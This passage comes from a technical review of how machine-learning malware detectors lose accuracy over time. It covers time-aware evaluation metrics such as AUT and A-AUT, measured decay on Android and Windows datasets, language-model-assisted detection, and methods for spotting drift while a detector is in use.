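The two detectors have the same AUT, but few people would want to run detector A in month 5, while someone who retrains every two months would do better with A. AUT doesn't show this difference, so a report should always include the monthly curve as well. AUT also gives the first and last months half the weight of the others, because each belongs to only one pair, and this slightly favors a detector that collapses at the end. The unweighted average of A's four scores is 0.71.

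Real detectors can also have similar AUTs overall but decay differently. Over the 48 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49, but Drebin scored higher in the first year (0.72 against 0.69) and lower in the second (0.51 against 0.55). Kan and colleagues therefore suggest also calculating AUT over shorter windows, such as three or twelve months.

They also prefer to calculate each point on the curve from that month's files alone. A cumulative curve, in which each point covers all the test files up to that month, is smoother but usually falls more slowly because the good results from the early months stay in the calculation.

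An AUT based on F1 can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes a detector makes. Kan and colleagues tuned the share of malware in Drebin's training set to get the best F1 on a validation period, and settled on 55% instead of about 10%. Drebin's AUT over 48 months rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053 and the malware it missed fell from 13,251 to 10,409. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a false alarm is. Separate AUTs for precision and recall show the change, with precision falling from 0.75 to 0.49 and recall rising from 0.39 to 0.54.

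Herzog and colleagues also measure the decline itself, using the Theil–Sen slope. This is the median change in F1 per month across all pairs of months, so one unusual month has little effect on it. The slope clearly separates the two detectors in the table, at about −16 percentage points a month for detector A and about −0.3 for detector B.

The group applied the slope to ten Android detectors, each updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The test ran for 30 months on an extended version of the dataset that Chow and colleagues built from Google Play apps. Every detector lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month. The slope is best read alongside the average score, because a detector that is bad from the start can have a very flat slope. The detector with the highest average F1, 43.5%, lost 0.93 points a month, while another lost only 0.81 but averaged 38.3%.

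AUT also ignores how many files lie behind each point. Transcendent's nearly empty December 2016 counts as much as a month with thousands of apps. For this reason, *EXE-Bench* uses a temporal F1 score instead. Weighting each month by its number of files would fix the problem of thin months, but a month in which the collector happened to gather far more files would then dominate the result. It seems simpler to keep AUT, print the number of malicious files under each point of the curve, and merge months that have too few.

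### Lucky splits

A test can follow all three rules and still give a misleading result because of the year it starts in. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They trained five detectors on one year of the Transcendent dataset, tested them on the next year, and repeated this for every pair of consecutive years. The table gives the AUT of F1 for three of the detectors. One of these, MalScan, treats an app's function calls as a network and measures how central each function is.

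| Training year | Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| **Mean** | | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

DeepDrebin's AUT ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across test years, although the detector, dataset and test length stayed the same. A researcher who tested only on 2018 would conclude that MalScan was the best of the three detectors, but it was clearly the worst in the other years. On the APIGraph dataset, the differences between years were smaller for most detectors but didn't disappear.

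Chow and colleagues suggest that a split may be lucky because the training year is unusually informative or because the malware changes little in the following year. The way the dataset was collected may also have contributed. The apps from 2014 to 2016 came from AndroZoo as it stood in mid-2017, and those from 2017 and 2018 came from a second round of collection in early 2019. Drebin and DeepDrebin did worst on the split that trains on the first round and tests on the second, and best on the split within the second round. With only four splits, this could be a coincidence, and the group did not test whether the collection rounds affected the results.

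Their remedy is the average area under time (A-AUT), which is a pair of numbers:

A-AUT = (μ, σ),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the AUTs from a series of rolling splits. To make the splits, a researcher chooses the length of the training window, *n*T, and of the test window, *n*E. The first split trains on the first *n*T months and tests on the *n*E months after them. Each later split starts *n*T months further on. A dataset of *D* months gives (*D* − *n*E)/*n*T splits, rounded down.

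Suppose a dataset covers the 72 months from January 2014 to December 2019. With 12 months for training and 12 for testing, there are five splits. The first trains on 2014 and tests on 2015, the second trains on 2015 and tests on 2016, and the last tests on 2019. With 24 months for testing, there are four splits, and the first trains on 2014 and tests on 2015–2016. If the test window is shorter than the training window, each split starts one test window after the previous one, so that there are no gaps between test windows. Training on 12 months and testing on 6 would therefore give ten splits.

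On Transcendent, Drebin's A-AUT is 0.72 (standard deviation 0.06) and DeepDrebin's is 0.70 (0.10). Drebin looks slightly better and steadier, but the difference between the means is small compared with the variation from year to year. Within each split, where both detectors are tested on the same files, Drebin was ahead by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08 in the first three splits and behind by 0.02 in the last. Most of its modest lead therefore comes from a single year. Chow and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report the AUT of every split when the averages are close.

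A-AUT takes more computing time, because the detector must be retrained for every split, and it needs a dataset covering several years. EMBER2024 covers 64 weeks, which allows rolling splits of a few weeks or months but is too short to show whether a detector's results for a whole year were good by chance. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate when it comes from four or five splits, especially if the test windows overlap. A-AUT is still much better than a single split, and few researchers have checked for this problem. In the group's survey of 42 Android datasets, researchers had tested on different time splits for only 7.

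### Reading a published accuracy claim

A reported accuracy of 99% is a poor starting point for judging a malware detector, because a small difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in recall. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on two sets of 11,000 apps with the same goodware but malware from different markets. Its accuracy was 99.4% on one set and 98.0% on the other, while its recall fell from 96% to 85%.

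The claim becomes useful once it includes recall and the false-positive rate, because readers can then work out the precision for their own share of malware. If the 99% comes from a balanced test set and the detector makes equal errors on both classes, its recall is 99% and its false-positive rate is 1%. On a network where one file in a hundred is malware, half of its alarms would be false. Arp and colleagues use almost the same numbers to explain the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector without considering how rare malware is. A high area under the ROC curve, another commonly reported figure, doesn't account for this either, because the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither depends on the share of malware.

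Readers also need to know how the researchers split the data. Phrases such as "ten-fold cross-validation", "random 80/20 split" or "held-out test set" without any dates usually mean that the detector trained on files from the same months as the test. Papers often don't describe the split, and Arp and colleagues report that their reviewers sometimes couldn't tell whether data snooping had taken place for this reason. A score from a random or undescribed split is safest treated as an upper bound. No standard correction exists. In TESSERACT's table, the realistic F1 was a little over half the cross-validation score for one detector and well under half for the other.

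If the test was in time order, the paper should report how long it lasted and plot the detector's score over time. An average over the first three months is weak evidence of how a detector will perform over a year without retraining. The most relevant score for a buyer is often the one just before the next planned update. The paper should also state whether the detector received new labels during the test, because results for a detector that analysts update every month aren't comparable to results for one that is never updated.

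Scores from different datasets or different years aren't comparable, even if both tests follow TESSERACT's rules. Drebin scores 0.72 on Transcendent but averages 0.88 on APIGraph, so a new detector that scores 0.80 on APIGraph does worse than Drebin on that dataset, even though 0.80 is higher than Drebin's score on Transcendent.

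## How fast detectors lose accuracy

Even when scores from two datasets aren't comparable, each dataset can show how far a detector's score falls from its starting point. Android detectors have shown the steepest falls. Windows detectors have usually stayed accurate longer, although some of the difference may come from how researchers built the tests. Unless noted, the detectors below received no updates after training.

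### A decade of Android apps

Haque and colleagues trained four detectors on LAMDA's apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year to measure the starting score. They tested the detectors on apps from 2016–2017 and from 2018–2025, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. LightGBM, a decision-tree model, started with an F1 of 0.97, fell to 0.59 on the 2016–2017 apps and averaged 0.47 on the later ones. The other three (a linear support vector machine, a neural network and XGBoost, also a decision-tree model) started between 0.95 and 0.97 and ended between 0.42 and 0.48.

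Nearly all of the loss was missed malware. LightGBM missed 2% of malicious apps at the start, 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025, while its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. For 10,000 apps, one in ten of them malicious, those rates give the following counts:

| | Start | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 983 | 495 | 359 |
| Malware missed | 17 | 505 | 641 |
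| False alarms | 242 | 167 | 117 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80% | 75% | 75% |

An operator who watches only the alarms would see them fall from 1,225 to 476, with about the same share correct. The alarms would not show that the detector now misses 641 malicious apps instead of 17. Overall accuracy is also a poor warning, since on LAMDA it fell only from 98% to 84%. To see the problem, the operator has to check some of the apps that the detector did not flag.

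The decline was uneven. Across 2016 and 2017, LightGBM's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.28. If most of that came from the difference between the years, F1 was roughly 0.88 in 2016 and 0.31 in 2017. Haque and colleagues do report a sharp drop between those years, a partial recovery in 2019–2022 and another drop from 2023 to 2024. A detector can therefore work tolerably for two years and lose most of its usefulness in the third, which an average loss per year would hide.

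The 2018–2025 average F1 includes 2024 and 2025, for which LAMDA has so little malware that F1 would fall even without drift. The share of malware missed, 64%, is a better measure of the damage, though the last two years make it noisy too. Haque and colleagues also selected features using apps from every year, so the detectors had a little information from after their training period.

The fall was smaller on APIGraph, the Android dataset with stricter labels. Haque and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on its 2012 apps. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014, then levelled off, averaging 0.68 in 2015–2018.

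Older tests also found large early losses. Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014, and its AUT was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and fourth. The AUT also varied widely within years. It rose from 0.32 in the first half of the third year to 0.46 in the second half, and was only 0.14 in the last three months of the fourth year. Sabbah and colleagues cite the 2023 paper that introduced HCC for an even faster fall, in which an Android detector trained on a year of apps dropped from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

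### Windows and PDF files

The most recent test on Windows files is by Joyce and colleagues, who used EMBER2024, a dataset that is 89% Windows files. *AsmRAG* (2026) covers a longer period and includes a conventional model built on EMBER's features. Saul and colleagues used BODMAS, a dataset of Windows files from 2019 and 2020 with dates and family labels. The table also includes two older tests by Kan and colleagues. *AsmRAG* does not describe the EMBER model in its comparison, but the other four detectors used static features and decision trees.

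| Files | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2024 (Joyce and colleagues) | 52 weeks to September 2024 | Next 12 weeks | 94.5% of malware caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Windows (*AsmRAG*) | Files from before the test period | June 2023 to December 2024 | F1 from 0.948 in the first quarter of the test to 0.905 in the last |
| BODMAS (Saul and colleagues) | September 2019 and earlier | October 2019 to September 2020 | F1 from about 0.975 to 0.91 |
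| EMBER, 2017–2018 (Kan and colleagues) | 3 months | Next 21 months | AUT of 0.80 |
| PDF files, 2012 (Kan and colleagues) | 4 weeks | Next 10 weeks | AUT of 0.97 |

The EMBER2024 result shows that a detector can still work well up to 12 weeks after training, but not how quickly its accuracy falls, because Joyce and colleagues report only one score for the whole period and none for files from the training weeks. They also used the test files themselves to set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, which an operator could not do.

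A Windows detector can fail suddenly. The BODMAS detector did well for about eight months before its recall dropped sharply. In Kan and colleagues' test on the older EMBER data, recall fell at the start of 2018. That drop may be due more to the dataset than to changes in malware, because EMBER's creators deliberately included more elusive samples in the 2018 edition.

### Why Windows detectors seem to last longer

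Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows has a longer development cycle than Android. They similarly suggest that PDF malware changes more slowly because the structure of PDF is stable. Two other explanations are that the tests were shorter and that the malware was easier to recognise.

In Kan and colleagues' tests, the Windows detector had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, while Drebin, on Android, had an AUT of 0.61 over its first 24 months. The test periods are too similar in length to explain the difference, and the Windows detector had trained on only three months of files, compared with twelve for Drebin.

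The share of malware, 37% in the Windows data and 10% in the Android data, doesn't explain much of the difference either. Drebin's average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.49 over those 24 months give an F1 of about 0.62. If 37% of the apps were malware and Drebin's error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise to about 0.97, but its F1 would rise only to about 0.65.

Short test periods limit what the PDF and EMBER2024 results can show. A test of ten or twelve weeks would have missed the drop on BODMAS, and Kan and colleagues say that their PDF test may have ended before much drift appeared.

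Easier samples are a harder explanation to rule out. Kan and colleagues' Windows malware had at least 40 antivirus detections, while their Android malware needed only 4. Chow and colleagues found that strict labelling hid much of the decay on APIGraph but made no clear difference on Transcendent. Haque and colleagues compared ten versions of LAMDA, each limited to malware with one exact number of detections, from 4 to 13. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.85 at the start to 0.24 in 2016–2017 on the 4-detection version, and from 0.84 to 0.21 on the 13-detection version. Greater agreement among the antivirus engines did not slow the decline, but the experiment stopped well short of 40 detections and used only Android apps.

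A fair comparison of platforms would use the same weeks and labelling rules for each. EMBER2024 comes closest, because Joyce and colleagues trained a separate detector for each file format. They scored the detectors by PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.999 for 64-bit Windows programs, 0.993 for both PDF files and Linux programs, and 0.988 for Android apps. The PDF, Linux and Android detectors used the same reduced set of features, and the Android detector scored lowest despite having four times as many training files as the PDF detector. Android malware may therefore be harder to detect even with recent training data. These scores don't show whether Android detectors decay faster, since they all cover the same 12 weeks.

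Slower change in Windows malware could plausibly explain much of the gap, but none of these tests isolates its effect. The sudden drop on BODMAS is a good reason not to let a Windows detector go a year without an update.

### New families and new versions of known ones

A detector can lose recall because new malware families appear or because known families change. Saul and colleagues counted these two kinds of misses separately for the BODMAS detector. The last two columns below combine their miss rates with the share of malware that came from new families.

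| Month | Malware from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Misses per 1,000, known | Misses per 1,000, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 35 | 17 |
| April 2020 | 5% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 28 | 5 |
| July 2020 | 23% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 85 | 17 |
| August 2020 | 9% | 14.4% | 18.5% | 131 | 17 |
| September 2020 | 15% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 130 | 41 |

Between October 2019 and September 2020, the detector's misses rose from 52 malicious files per 1,000 to 171, and known families accounted for about 80% of the increase. In 11 of the 12 months, a sample from a new family was more likely to get past the detector than one from a known family, but known families produced most of the missed malware because they were so common.

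Some of these misses may be older versions from a family that was rare in the training data, that the detector never learned well, and that later became common. The table groups all known families together, so it doesn't show which misses came from this and which came from changes in the code.

EMBER2024 also suggests that new families cause only a small part of the loss over a few months. Its test set has 2,709 files from 75 families that each appear at least ten times there and never in the training set. They make up under 1% of the test malware, while the detector missed 5.5% of all test malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Even if it had missed every one of the 2,709 files, they would explain only about a sixth of the misses. (This leaves out smaller new families and malware without a family name.)

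Joyce and colleagues also tested the detector on those 2,709 files plus all the goodware in the test set. Its PR AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. New families were probably harder to detect, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because malware made up half of the full test set and under 1% of this one.

A better comparison is with the EMBER2024 malware that no antivirus engine flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues tested it against the same goodware and got a PR AUC of only 0.57. Malware made up about 2% of that test, which should have made a high score easier to reach. This malware was therefore much harder to detect than malware from new families.

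On Android, changes in which malware families are circulating seem to matter more. *Drift Forensics* traced most of a detector's decline to the rise of two families. Chow and colleagues' comparison of the Transcendent and APIGraph datasets fits this. New families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, the harder dataset, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. The datasets also differ in their labels and sources, so family turnover is only part of the explanation.

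Android malware can also change within a family. Haque and colleagues followed ten families that appear in every year of LAMDA up to 2024. Most, including the adware family airpush, had fairly stable features, but umpay, fakeapp and dnotua changed sharply around 2017 and 2018, about when the detectors performed poorly.

A new family name doesn't always mean unfamiliar features. The share of LAMDA's malware made up of apps that were the only member of their family rose from 3% in 2013 to 42% in 2017 and 66% in 2020, yet the detectors' scores partly recovered between 2017 and 2020. Family novelty alone is therefore not enough for choosing which samples to label for an update.

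### Features that last

Sabbah and colleagues found that static features stayed useful for longer than dynamic ones, even though dynamic features are harder to disguise. They used KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, to compare static features such as permissions with counts of the system calls that each app made while running. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.95 on later apps when trained on static features from 2008–2014, but only 0.76 when trained on system calls. When they split the data at random instead of by date, the gap was much smaller, with 0.98 for static features and 0.94 for system calls.

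Combining both kinds of feature gave good scores in the random split but did not stop the decay. The choice of learning algorithm made little difference, although the group tested every algorithm only at its default settings.

KronoDroid has far more apps for some years than for others, and Sabbah and colleagues evened out the numbers by adding artificial samples made by blending real ones. They appear to have balanced the test years as well, so some of the later apps in these results were probably artificial.

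A feature can also seem to resist drift because it was never very useful. Sabbah and colleagues turned the raw bytes of apps from another dataset into colour images, and reported that these resisted drift better than sequences of system functions. A detector trained on images from 2019–2020 had an accuracy of 0.62 in 2021, 0.62 in 2022 and 0.67 in 2023. Its accuracy did not fall, but guessing would have scored 0.50 because half of the test set was malware.

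Using fewer features has a similar trade-off. When Haque and colleagues cut LAMDA's features from 4,561 to fewer than 1,000, LightGBM's F1 on the 2018–2025 apps rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50. But its precision on the 2016–2017 apps fell from 90% to 75%, and the support vector machine's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 17%.

To make features more stable, APIGraph groups Android system functions that do similar jobs and treats each group as one feature. If a malware author replaces a function with an equivalent one, the app still has the same feature. This should help with rewritten versions of known malware, but it can't do much when a family with quite different behaviour becomes common.

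### Training on what stays the same

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, argue that detectors lose accuracy partly because of how they are usually trained. The usual method pools samples from all dates and favors any pattern that predicts the label on average, so a pattern that worked very well in one half of the training period and badly in the other can still get a large weight.

Zheng and colleagues use two versions of the adware family airpush to illustrate what a detector should learn. The 2014 version used a timer to show the user an advertisement every 24 hours. After Android 8 restricted background activity, a later version kept itself running by waking the phone. Both versions downloaded adverts from a web address and pushed them through a background service. Hiddad, another adware family, did the same. A detector that had learned this shared behaviour could recognise the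 later version of airpush and perhaps Hiddad. However, many harmless apps also download things from the web, so the behaviour a detector learns must be rare enough among them. Zheng and colleagues therefore want features that are stable over time and also separate malware from goodware well.

Their method belongs to a field called invariant learning. They divide the training data into periods by date and look for an internal representation φ(*x*) of an app that has the same relationship with the label *y* in every period:

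E[*y* | φ(*x*), period *e*] = E[*y* | φ(*x*), period *e*′] for every pair of periods.

In practice, training minimises the detector's errors plus a penalty for breaking this rule:

Σ *R*ₑ + λ × penalty,

where *R*ₑ is the average error in period *e* and λ sets how much stability counts. In the version that Zheng and colleagues build on, the penalty depends on whether scaling all of the detector's scores up or down would reduce the error in a given period. If it would, the detector's patterns don't fit that period properly, and the penalty grows. TIF adapts this idea to malware, where one class contains many very different families. It gives each class several reference points instead of one, and encourages samples of the same class to push the model in similar directions whatever their date.

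In time-ordered tests on ten years of Android apps, Zheng and colleagues found that TIF slowed the decline and beat earlier methods, especially soon after deployment. TIF is more useful for a detector that gets regular updates than for one that must run for years without them, because it can only find patterns that stayed stable during the training period, which later malware may not show. They did not consider attackers who deliberately target the detector.

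### Language models and behaviour reports

Saul and colleagues tried to make detection from sandbox reports last longer by having a language model write the rules. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the reports of 4,307 malicious Windows files from the first month of BODMAS and asked it to turn suspicious behaviour into rules that a computer could check. It wrote 13,998 rules. They kept the 8,648 that worked, matched the file they came from and flagged none of the 7,006 harmless files from that month. They then clustered rules with similar names so that many copies of one rule would not count as separate evidence.

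A file that matches no rules is labelled benign, and one that matches more than six clusters is labelled malicious. Gemini classifies the files in between, using the report. Trident, the full system, takes a majority vote of these rules, Gemini's own classification and the static detector from the tables above.

Over the 12 test months, Trident's F1 was about 0.975 at both the start and the end, while the static detector's fell to 0.91. On average, Trident caught 96.4% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.03%, compared with 93.6% and 0.1% for the static detector. Trident also did slightly better than a version of the static detector that Saul and colleagues retrained every month with new labels.

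The sandbox reports alone don't explain this, because three conventional detectors trained on the same reports all suffered from drift in the later months, consistent with Sabbah and colleagues' result for system calls. Saul and colleagues think Gemini's general knowledge made the difference. In one earlier sandbox dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. A conventional model would treat it as a sign of malware, whereas a language model can recognize it as the name of a music service.

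In Saul and colleagues' figures, the rules' greater stability seems to come mostly from doing better on known malware families, although the researchers attribute it to doing better on new ones. In September 2020, the rules with Gemini's help missed 3.4% of malware from known families, against 15.3% for the static detector. Per 1,000 malicious files, the rules missed about 116 fewer than the static detector, about 101 of them from known families.

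The malware that the rules missed usually had very short reports, because it had crashed or had detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour. Trident keeps the static detector because it can still classify these files. Running a file in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more, so Saul and colleagues expect a company would use faster methods for the easy files.

Other language-model systems have declined less than conventional detectors in time-ordered tests. *AsmRAG* looks up known samples with similar machine code and uses a language model to compare them. Its F1 fell by 1.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the model using EMBER's features. On Android apps from 2017 to 2021, the language-model agents in *MARD* (2026) kept an F1 above 0.84 every year. The agents in *Moirae* (2026), which had no malware training, kept an accuracy of about 87% to 92%, but their recall dropped to about 77%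 in 2021 because some apps did not show their malicious behaviour while the agents were exploring them.

Both Android papers compare their agents with CL-Malware, a trained detector. Its accuracy in 2021 was 71% in *MARD* and 62% in *Moirae*, so the size of the agents' advantage depends a good deal on the test.

Language models don't always help. Sabbah and colleagues gave two of them 30 labelled apps as examples and had them classify apps from other years. Both models' performance varied over time, although one had near-perfect median scores on data from emulated phones. But the models received each app only as 30 numbers produced by a statistical summary, so they could not use what they had learned in training about permissions or system calls. The main experiment also had only ten test apps for each pair of years, so one mistake changed the accuracy by ten percentage points.

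A language model may have an unfair advantage even when the test files are in date order. The conventional detectors in these tests learned only from older files, but the language models learned from text collected years later, which could include public analyses of the test malware. *MARD* and *Moirae* test on apps from 2021 and earlier, so their results don't show how well the agents would have done when those apps were new.

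Saul and colleagues checked for this problem with malicious files first seen in 2026, after the language model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025. A newer version of Gemini wrote rules from 4,307 of them, and the rules caught 93.9% of the remaining 589. This is close to the 94.2% that the rules alone caught on BODMAS, so memorised samples probably don't explain their success. But the training and test files both came from 2026, so the evidence that the rules last for a year still comes only from the files of 2019 and 2020. The group also had no new goodware for measuring false alarms.

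## Noticing drift while the detector is in use

The decay curves in the earlier sections require a correct label for every test file. A company running a detector doesn't have those labels when the files arrive. Antivirus verdicts can take months to settle, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 samples a day on its own. By the time the company can see that recall has fallen, the missed malware may have been running for months.

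The company has each file's features and the detector's score, and drift monitoring uses these to estimate where the detector is likely to be wrong. In their plan for EMBER2024, Alharbi and Syed use alarms on single files to flag verdicts that may be unreliable, and alarms on whole weeks to signal that the detector itself needs checking.

The easiest signal of drift to compute is the detector's own confidence, measured for example by how far a file's score lies from the threshold. But Herzog and colleagues point out that neural networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence on data unlike their training data. Researchers have therefore built separate measures of how unfamiliar a file is.

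### Comparing a file with past members of its class

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, set out to identify an ageing detector before its performance falls. Their method, conformal evaluation, compares each new file with past files from the class that the detector has just assigned to it. Barbero and colleagues later refined it as Transcendent. For a file that the detector labels as malware, it works like this:

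1. A nonconformity measure gives the file a number α* for how unlike past malware it is. For a linear detector such as Drebin, this can be the file's closeness to the boundary between malware and goodware.
2. The same measure gives a number α to each malware sample in a calibration set, which comes from the training data.
3. The file's p-value is the share of calibration samples that are at least as unusual as the file: *p* = (number of samples with α ≥ α*) ÷ (number of samples).
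4. If *p* is below the threshold for malware, the system rejects the verdict and holds the file for review. Goodware has its own threshold.

Suppose the calibration set has ten malware samples, at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5 from the boundary, and the threshold is 0.2. The detector labels three new files as malware:

| New file | Distance from boundary | Calibration samples at least as close | p-value | Outcome |
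|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 | Verdict accepted |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | Verdict rejected |
| C | 3.0 | 10 | 1.0 | Verdict accepted |

A single rejection is weak evidence of drift. If nothing had changed, a new malware sample would be equally likely to fall in any of the 11 positions before, between and after the ten calibration distances. Two of those positions give a p-value below 0.2, so the system would reject about 18% of such files even without drift. A rejection rate well above the expected level is stronger evidence.

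File C shows a limitation of this nonconformity measure. The file gets the highest possible p-value because it is far from the boundary, even if it looks nothing like the ten calibration samples. A new kind of malware that falls far on the goodware side of the boundary would likewise pass as typical goodware. Other measures, such as distance from the centre of the class, can catch such files. Barbero and colleagues stress that the method works only as well as the measure it uses.

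The p-value for the predicted class is called credibility. A second number, confidence, is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If file A also had a p-value of 0.3 as goodware, its credibility would be 0.4 and its confidence 0.7. Some systems multiply the two, which here gives 0.28, so that a file scores high only if it resembles its predicted class and differs from the other one.

Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds by trying random pairs on the calibration data. They kept the pair with the best F1 on the accepted files among those that rejected fewer than 15% of files. This method needs labels only for old data.

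The original Transcend retrained the detector once for every training sample, leaving that sample out each time. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their Android data. Their fastest alternative, which holds out one part of the training data for calibration, took 11.5 hours, but its quality depends on which samples are in that part. A version that holds out each of several parts in turn and decides by majority vote took 36.6 hours.

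Barbero and colleagues also found that Transcend's first Android test had been too easy. Jordaney and colleagues had simulated drift by training on one dataset and testing on another. By one statistical measure, those datasets differed more than three times as much as the training and test periods in Barbero and colleagues' data, where the drift was natural.

### What rejection costs

Kan and colleagues applied Transcendent's rejection to the two detectors from their four-year TESSERACT test. They ran each detector with the usual share of malware in its training set and with the larger share they had tuned to improve F1.

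| Detector | AUT without rejection | AUT with rejection | Apps quarantined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.50 | 0.54 | 29,391 |
| Drebin, more malware in training | 0.51 | 0.56 | 10,891 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.49 | 0.61 | 35,127 |
| DeepDrebin, more malware in training | 0.53 | 0.64 | 19,695 |

Rejection quarantined about 15% of all the test apps for the standard Drebin, or 612 a month, and raised its AUT by 0.04. A company's analysts, reviewing 80 samples a day, would need nearly eight working days every month to check them. Retraining Drebin on just 1,993 labelled apps over the same four years raised its AUT to 0.63. DeepDrebin gained much more from rejection. Changing the training mix reduced the number of quarantined apps for both detectors.

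Researchers normally calculate the score after rejection only on the files the detector kept. The gain in score therefore excludes both the benefit of any malware that analysts find in quarantine and the harm of delaying thousands of harmless apps.

### Distance in a learned space

CADE, a method from 2021, measures unfamiliarity by distance instead. As Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) describe in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the features from that list. The list serves as the file's position. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, much as in HCC. The centre of each class is the average position of its training files.

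For a new file at distance *d* from the centre of a class, the anomaly score is

|*d* − median distance| ÷ (*b* × spread),

where the median distance comes from the training files of that class and *b* is a constant. Herzog and colleagues give the spread as the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between the training files' distances and their median. (Yang and colleagues' formula uses the median distance itself.) CADE calculates this score for every class and keeps the lowest, so a file gets a high final score only if it fits none of them.

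Suppose training malware has a median distance of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, training goodware has a median of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1, and *b* is 1. A new file lies 2.0 from the malware centre and 2.4 from the goodware centre. Its anomaly scores are 5 for malware and 16 for goodware, so its final score is the lower of the two, 5. Analysts can review every file above a fixed score, or start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. Unlike the boundary measure, CADE can flag a file such as C, which is far from both the boundary and all the training data.

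HCC has a similar score, called the pseudo-loss. It measures how badly a new file's position fits its nearest neighbours in the training data, using the predicted label because the true one is unknown.

An analyst can't tell from a high distance what has changed. CADE can identify the features that make a file unusual, but an analyst may still learn little from them about what the program does. DREAM, a 2025 method for Android malware, works with behaviour concepts instead. According to Alharbi and Syed, it uses them to detect drift, explain it and adapt the detector. The concepts are DREAM's own, and its creators mention linking them to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, only as a possible extension.

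### Monitoring whole batches

Another approach is to look for changes in a whole batch of files. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, put the samples of an Android malware family in date order and divided them into batches of 50. They grouped each pair of neighbouring batches into clusters of similar samples and calculated how well separated the clusters were. For one sample, this measure, the silhouette coefficient, is

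(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to the other samples in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the samples in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the coefficient is 0.6. An alarm went off when the average coefficient changed by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next.

Mishra and Stamp tested the alarm by retraining a model only when it went off. Across five families, this took 256 trainings, about 60% of the 423 needed to retrain at every batch, and average accuracy was less than 1% lower. This is weaker evidence for the alarm than it seems, because they didn't compare it with retraining at a random 60% of batches, which might have worked just as well.

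The dates are also doubtful. In all five families, the earliest sample is dated 29 February 2008, before the first Android phone went on sale, so this is probably a default date. The method also needs some labels, since each batch contained samples of one known family. The models only had to tell that family from another, and the experiment included no goodware.

Kalný and colleagues looked for drift in the rules that a detector learns. They took the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024, trained a small decision tree on each time window and converted it into if–then rules. To measure how much the rules relied on each feature, they gave each rule a weight of 1 and split it equally among the rule's conditions. For example, one rule might test a file's entropy (how random its bytes look) and an imported library, while another tests only entropy. Entropy then gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the library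 gets 0.5, or 75% and 25% of the total. If the shares were reversed in the next window, the detector would be relying on quite different evidence.

The most reliable version used two-month windows and compared the feature shares by correlation. Accuracy tended to hold up better in the following window when the two rule sets were more alike. The correlation between this similarity and the change in accuracy averaged 0.42 across the six pairs of families, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81. For Transcendent's rejection rate, tested in the same way, the correlation averaged 0.23 with its faster calibration and −0.08 with the majority vote. The two approaches did well on different pairs, so Kalný and colleagues suggest combining them.

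However, these results are for telling one malware family from another. When the trees had to separate a family from goodware, which is closer to a detector's job, no measure was reliable. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same signal would have suggested a drop in accuracy for one family but not the other. Two-week windows gave even weaker results against goodware. The study also had few windows, so each correlation is based on few data points.

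An earlier rule-based method did much better on an easier task. In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) detected drift with 92% accuracy across six families. But they created the drift themselves, with a tool that alters malware until it evades a detector. Samples from before and after the change are therefore clearly separated, whereas real families can change gradually and in many ways at once.

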